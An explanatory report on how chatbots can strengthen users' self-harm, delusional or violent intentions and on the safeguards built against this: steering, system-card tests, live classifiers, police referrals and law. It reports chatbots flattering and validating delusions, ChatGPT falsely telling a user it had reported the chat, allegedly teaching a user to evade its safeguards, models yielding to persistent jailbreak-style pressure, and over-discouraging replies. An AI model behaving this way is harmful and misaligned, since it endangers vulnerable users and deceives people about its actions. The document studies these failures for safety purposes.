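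The researchers tested capping on prompts that ask a model to play a character who would answer harmful questions. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in two of the models, without making them worse at mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions or a test of emotional intelligence. Before any steering, these prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a cut of that size would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

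There is much less evidence on vulnerable users, and it consists of single conversations that the researchers replayed with capping. In one, a user came to believe that the model was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. The original model told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, the model hedged and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, a user who had grown attached to the model wanted to leave the world behind. The original model endorsed this, whereas the capped one recognised signs of serious distress. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so these examples can't show whether the capped replies would have changed what a person wrote next.

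None of the three models was among the most capable even at the time, and all were of a type that anyone can inspect internally. Lu and colleagues say it is still an open problem how to make capping practical in a real product or get the same stability through training.

### What companies report about newer models

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, covers conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that suggested a risk, but it did much worse in longer conversations.

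For the longer test, Anthropic's policy experts described a type of user, and an older Claude model played that user. A conversation counted as a success only if the model being tested behaved appropriately throughout. The table shows the success rate with and without the standing instructions Anthropic uses in its app, claude.ai.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
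| Without the app's instructions | 58 (±14) | 60 (±14) | 63 (±10) | 69 (±9) |
| With the app's instructions | 100 | 94 (±7) | 90 (±6) | 90 (±9) |

The margins are too wide to rank the models. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points suggests a test of only about 50 conversations. The difference between the rows is far larger, which means much of the protection comes from written instructions rather than training. Other companies can build products on the same models without those instructions, so people who confide in those products may get the less reliable behaviour. The card for Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 describes a similar pattern. Anthropic found that responses about self-harm had got worse in some ways, and largely dealt with this by changing the app's instructions.

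Anthropic's reviewers also read the Fable 5.1 conversations and found that the model asked directly about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor had. But it sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way to cope, validated people's fears about seeking help, or "mildly amplified" their bad experiences with crisis services. These remarks always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. A test that checked only for discouragement would have passed these replies, even though a user looking for reasons not to call a helpline could have found one in them.

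The reviewers also found problems in long conversations on other subjects. The model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and it was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist if the user called the exercise academic. These tests covered misuse, not users working themselves up to violence, but a chatbot that gives way to a persistent researcher may also give way to a persistent user with a grievance.

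Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5. All of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models on synthetic users. *DelusionEval* and the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, which compare several companies' models, also found large improvements in many newer models, so the progress is probably real. None of these tests measured whether a person's intentions grew stronger.

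### What a less agreeable chatbot might lose

A chatbot that flatters less may be less pleasant to talk to. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The company had seen something similar in 2025. It thought Haiku 4.5 was best at correcting course because its training emphasised pushing back, which users could find excessive. When it reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5, the model corrected course less often.

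Outright refusal seems to be a smaller problem. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless questions about self-harm without the app's instructions, and 0.45% of them with those instructions. But a chatbot that answers every question can still make a person feel judged.

Training a chatbot to be colder could do serious harm to people who have little other support. The therapy chatbot in Heinz and colleagues' trial may have helped partly because it was warm. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that a cold model can be as accurate as the original, but they didn't test whether a distressed person would keep talking to it. Someone who left might call a friend or find a companion app with weaker safeguards.

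A chatbot can also be wrong to contradict a user. The woman's friend may really have lied, and a chatbot that had learned to dispute every grievance would be as careless with the facts as one that accepted them all, because it has heard only her side. It is harder to respond when a user says that self-harm helps. Agreeing would validate a belief that could keep the person doing it, but a flat denial may seem like a refusal to listen. Anthropic instructed the model not to describe self-harm as effective, even if the user does. The model can still respond to the distress behind the remark.

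In research on police questioning, adults changed more of their answers when an interviewer criticised them sternly, but some may have gone along without believing their new answers. A further risk, then, is that a user who meets with disapproval will tell the chatbot the anger has passed but keep the plan. Anyone judging the chatbot by the transcript would count that conversation as a success.

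## How can escalation be detected and interrupted during a conversation?

Training can't prevent every bad reply, so AI companies also run separate systems that check conversations as they happen. These systems have to detect that a user may be in danger, or that the chatbot is making matters worse, and then respond in a way that helps.

### The stages of a live safeguard

In the earlier example of the man whose brother humiliated him at a family dinner, a safeguard first uses a program called a classifier to score each of his messages for signs of danger. "Part of me might want to hurt him" could score 4 out of 10, which is too low to trigger an alarm because many people write such things after a quarrel.

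The safeguard can then look at the trend. One simple method is to keep a running score, which is 80% of the previous running score plus the score of the new message. Suppose the man's first five messages score 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. A system that reacted only to single scores of 7 or more would ignore them all. The running score would be 3, 6.4, 9.1, 12.3 and 14.8, so it would pass a limit of 12 on the fourth message. A user who made one violent joke and then changed the subject would never reach that limit. (These numbers are invented.)

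Danger can also build up across separate conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. A specialised model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. If the man came back the next day and asked for help persuading his brother to meet him alone, such a note could lead ChatGPT to reply more cautiously.

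Once the system detects a problem, it can change the chatbot's reply or hand the conversation to another model. OpenAI already sends some sensitive conversations to safer models. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest checking each reply before the user sees it and replacing it with a calmer one if necessary. In their experiment, rewriting one reply to be safer also made the chatbot's later replies slightly less concerning.

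The remaining steps involve other people. The table lists what OpenAI does or plans to do, most of it described in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

| Step | Danger to the user | Danger to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reply | Refuse information about methods, give helplines | Refuse help with planning, end the chat if the user fixates on violence (announced October 2026) |
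| Human review | Trained staff read flagged conversations | The same, and staff can ban the account |
| Tell a contact | A parent, or an adult the user has nominated | A parent, if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence |
| Tell the police | Not under the policy OpenAI described in 2025 | If the risk seems imminent and credible |

OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Its Trusted Contact feature is a milder alternative for adults. The user nominates someone in advance, and ChatGPT warns the user before that person gets an alert. Staff aim to review each case in under an hour. The alert contains only a statement that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with no transcript. The feature can't help people who never turn it on, and someone who has fallen out with everyone may have nobody to nominate.

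### How accurate are these systems?

OpenAI reports that tracking context improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, but by only 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, the improvements were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% safe responses or from 60% to 90%. The safety summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes, which could make ChatGPT wary of a harmless user in later conversations.

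Weilnhammer and colleagues tested their automated judge on conversations they already knew to be high-risk or low-risk. Its median AUC was 0.98, which means it would score a high-risk conversation above a low-risk one about 98% of the time. These were clear-cut cases, and the judge rated the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's danger. The researchers warn against using their method to predict what an individual will do.

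Judging a detector of dangerous users requires knowing how many of them it misses and how often it flags someone harmless. OpenAI has published neither figure in its descriptions of these systems.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if very few people are in danger. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the people who are in danger (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of those who aren't (its specificity). The table shows the results for a million users. The first column assumes that 0.15% are in danger, borrowing OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent. The second assumes that one user in 100,000 is about to attack someone. All the figures are illustrative.

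| Among a million users | 0.15% in danger | 1 in 100,000 in danger |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger | 1,500 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 1,350 | 9 |
| People missed | 150 | 1 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 12% | 0.09%, or 1 in about 1,100 |
| The same, after a second check of equal accuracy | 92% | 7.5% |

At 700 million weekly users, the first column implies nearly 8 million alarms a week. If each took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 16,500 full-time reviewers. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the company gave this work to a tiny group that couldn't keep up.

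A second check helps a lot, but the last row is too optimistic because it assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A novelist's violent scene that set off a false alarm in the first check might well set off another in the second. A company could also make the detector stricter. With 99.99% specificity, about 1 alarm in 12 in the second column would be correct if the detector still caught 9 of the 10 dangerous people, but a stricter detector usually misses more of them.

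The right threshold therefore depends on what the system does when an alarm goes off. If 12% of alarms are correct, showing a helpline number each time is reasonable, since users flagged by mistake can ignore it. Sending police to 1,100 homes to find one attacker could not be justified.

Checking the chatbot's replies avoids much of this difficulty. Bad replies are far more common than planned attacks, and a false alarm usually just makes a reply slightly more cautious. The system would only have to detect that "You want to hurt him" is stronger than what the man wrote, without predicting whether he will hurt his brother.

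The case of Allan Brooks suggests that such a check is feasible. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a delusional spiral with ChatGPT in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the whole conversation. ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI. Adler also ran classifiers that OpenAI had helped to develop on a sample of ChatGPT's messages, and they labelled more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement. These classifiers could probably have flagged the problem during the conversation.

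### What OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Detecting a dangerous user leaves open the question of what to do next. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher's aide at a secondary school, and then herself.

OpenAI's automated system flagged her account in June 2025 because she was describing scenarios of gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed her messages. According to Mother Jones (2026), some staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the attack.

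Sixteen days after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing (O'Leary, 2026). Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. It had also discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public. O'Leary promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

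Banning the first account evidently didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT, and reviewers lost track of her. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", apparently before the attack. If the new criteria were already in use before the attack, reviewing old bans under them might have led OpenAI to report her in time for police to act. O'Leary did not mention any such review.

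There is no agreed account of what ChatGPT wrote to the Tumbler Ridge shooter. In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it described as parts of the conversations. The chatbot allegedly gave a vivid description of a weapon's effect in a classroom and told her how to get around its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the journalist was still seeking answers from OpenAI. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further media report in November, which alleged that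 ChatGPT had given advice about weapons and taken part in graphic violent fantasies for months.

If these reports are accurate, the advice was assistance, and the shared fantasies could have amplified her ideation by making it more detailed.

The New York Times (2026) reports that survivors filed 30 lawsuits in September, arguing that OpenAI should have told the police. Victims' families had filed seven in April. The September suits also allege that ChatGPT induced the attack, according to The Guardian (2026). The two claims need different evidence, because OpenAI could have been wrong to stay silent even if ChatGPT's replies had no effect on the shooter. Her own messages might have been enough warning.

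Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented an attack in February. Police might have found a way to intervene, or they might have visited and found no grounds to act. Warning signs are also easier to recognise in hindsight. To judge the original decision fairly, one would need to know how many other users had written similar things and hurt no one.

### What the police receive

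OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out. OpenAI has promised its first safety report for early 2027, with updates every six months.

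In March 2026, a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and his messages escalated to threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), an officer thought they showed repeated rehearsal and planning. The woman had also saved threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he had told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but that his lawyer later said he owned none.

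The other case is less clear. Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer, accusing him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He was released with an electronic tag after 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. Rijo reports that the lawyer complained that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

The Florida police also had only the user's side of the conversation. If a user wrote "on Saturday, when he's alone", it would matter whether he had volunteered this or was answering a question that assumed he would act. Without the replies, neither a court nor a researcher can tell whether the chatbot amplified the intention. A threat can still be dangerous without them, and police may need to protect someone before they can read everything.

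Anthropic also reports users to police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals within six weeks, one over alleged threats against the company's chief executive, and criticises the lack of a published threshold for referral.

### Replies that don't lead

A safeguard that catches a bad reply has to replace it with a better one, and police interviewing offers a useful model. In the early 1990s, after a series of wrongful convictions, police in England and Wales adopted a method called PEACE, which stands for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. The interviewer explains the purpose of the interview, asks for an account in the person's own words, then asks clarifying questions, and only after that challenges inconsistencies. A 2014 meta-analysis by Meissner and colleagues found that, in experiments,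 this kind of interview produced fewer false confessions than accusatory questioning without producing fewer true ones.

Like an interviewer, a chatbot can ask open questions and keep to the user's own words, including any doubts the user expresses. But an interviewer mainly wants an accurate account, whereas a chatbot should also make harm less likely. If it asks only neutral questions, the user might take its failure to object as agreement. At some point the chatbot has to say plainly that hurting someone would be wrong and refuse to help.

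Clinicians try to strike a similar balance with patients who have delusions. They generally avoid both agreeing with the belief and arguing about it, because arguing may lead the patient to hide it. Instead, they respond to the fear or distress, ask how the patient came to the belief, and explore other explanations. Sim's *AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots* describes a paper by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, who studied 20 media reports of delusions involving chatbots. Morrin's paper recommends that users and clinicians help design the safeguards.

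The table applies these ideas to the man's conversation.

| Purpose | Escalating version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the feeling | "You want to hurt him because he hurt you first." | "It sounds as if that dinner was really painful." |
| Leave the premise open | The same sentence treats "might" as "want" | "You said part of you might want to hurt him, and that you don't really know." |
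| Ask an open question | "When you hurt him, what do you want him to understand?" | "What has been going through your mind since then?" |
| Point to a person | "Shall we plan what you'll do on Saturday?" | "Is there someone you trust whom you could talk to before Saturday?" |

The first rewritten sentence validates his feeling, but not a belief about what his brother meant or a plan to retaliate. The second gives his doubt as much weight as his anger. If his answer leaves any uncertainty about his intention, the chatbot should ask directly whether he is thinking of hurting his brother. This is a yes-or-no question, but it isn't leading, because he can answer "no" as easily as "yes". If he says yes, the chatbot should turn to keeping both of them safe that night. No one has tested whether this reply would calm a real person.

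### Does asking about suicide make it more likely?

The best evidence suggests that a direct question about suicide does not plant the idea, as a developer might worry it would. In a 2005 trial by Gould and colleagues, 2,342 American high-school students filled in a questionnaire, which included questions about suicide for a randomly chosen half of them. Two days later, 4.7% of that half and 3.9% of the others reported having had suicidal thoughts since the first questionnaire, a difference that chance could easily explain. Students who had symptoms of depression or had previously attempted suicide were no worse off for answering the questions. In 2014, Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts in any of them.

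These studies tested neutral questions from researchers, so they don't show that it is safe for a chatbot to keep returning to suicide for months, or to respond to a "yes" by treating the plan as reasonable. There is also much less research on asking people whether they want to hurt someone else.

The wording of questions about suicide matters too. McCabe and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, studied recordings of psychiatric appointments. About three-quarters of the questions about suicidal thoughts invited a "no", as in "No thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients were more likely to deny such thoughts when asked this way. A chatbot that asks "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" also invites a reassuring answer that might be false. It could instead ask "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", which doesn't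 steer the user towards a "no".

### Breaks, limits and warnings

ChatGPT sometimes reminds users to take a break after long use. A reminder may help someone who is losing sleep, but no published trial appears to have tested whether reminders weaken a harmful intention. A reminder after several hours could also come too late, since the replies in Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulations became much worse within ten turns.

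There is better evidence for limiting the length of a conversation. *DelusionEval* found that GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often when its context included hundreds of earlier messages. Starting a new conversation would remove those messages, including the chatbot's earlier flattery, but it would also remove any record of the danger unless the company kept a separate note, such as a safety summary. The safest option may be to start a new conversation and keep a note of the user's warning signs.

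Brooks's recovery fits this idea. According to Fortune, he escaped his delusion with help from another chatbot, Google Gemini, which had not been part of the conversations that produced it. This is a single case, and Brooks may already have had doubts when he consulted Gemini.

Ending a conversation is riskier. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats with users who fixate on seriously harming someone, and that it might temporarily pause the accounts of users who do this repeatedly. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in 2025, it instructed them not to use that ability if someone might be in imminent danger. Ending the chat stops the chatbot from strengthening the user's intention, but it also gives up a chance to calm them down, and they may switch to a product with weaker safeguards. A sensible compromise would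 be to stop discussing the violence and keep offering help.

General warnings probably help real people less than they helped the simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model, who correctly discounted every reply. Specific notices seem more promising, because people resisted a manipulative chatbot much better when the interface showed them its tactics. For the man, a notice such as "You wrote 'might', and the last reply left that out" would probably be more useful than a warning that AI can make mistakes.

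### What the law requires

California, with SB 243, and New York, with Article 47 of its General Business Law, were among the first American states to regulate companion chatbots.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol to detect such messages and refer users to crisis services |
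| Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | If a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | At the start, and every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| Reporting | Annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

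Neither law requires a company to track whether a user's intention is growing, to avoid leading questions, or to have a protocol for threats against other people. A company could comply by showing a helpline number while its chatbot kept validating the user's plan. California's reports will show how often companies referred users to crisis services, but not how many of those users were in danger or got help. Companies also need to know who is a minor to apply the special rules for minors. OpenAI estimates users' ages automatically, but TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) warns that such predictions have limits.

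American law doesn't generally require technology companies to report threats of violence, which is the gap Van Dort's title refers to. Federal law allows many communications providers to disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require them to. Since the 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, therapists in California have had a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. Chatbot companies aren't therapists, but the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may test whether they have a similar duty.

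### Privacy and people who stop confiding

A legal duty to report could lead companies to report too many users, because they would face penalties for missing a dangerous one but might face none for a false alarm. Those false alarms would harm the people reported. *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), an interview with Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, cautions that automatic reporting is more complicated than it sounds. To find a few dangerous people, a company has to scan everyone's conversations, and its staff will read some very private messages from people who pose no threat.

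Users who fear exposure may also stop confiding. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 after telling ChatGPT thoughts she had hidden from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her mother, Laura Reiley, has suggested that her daughter may have held back from the therapist because she feared being hospitalized against her will. Someone alerted by ChatGPT might have helped her, but she might not have confided in it either if she had known it could send alerts.

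A user who stops confiding in a chatbot would lose something valuable if it was calming her and encouraging her to see a doctor, but she might be safer if it was strengthening her harmful intention. Companies therefore have good reason to improve the chatbot's replies before they expand reporting, since better replies help users whom the detector misses and don't reveal what anyone confided.

When someone else needs to know, it is better for the user to have agreed in advance, as with Trusted Contact, or at least to know the rules. That won't work for every threat to another person, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to nominate a contact and the possible victim has agreed to nothing. If the danger is serious and imminent, there is a strong argument for telling the police without the user's consent. The company should then give the police both the user's messages and the chatbot's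 replies.
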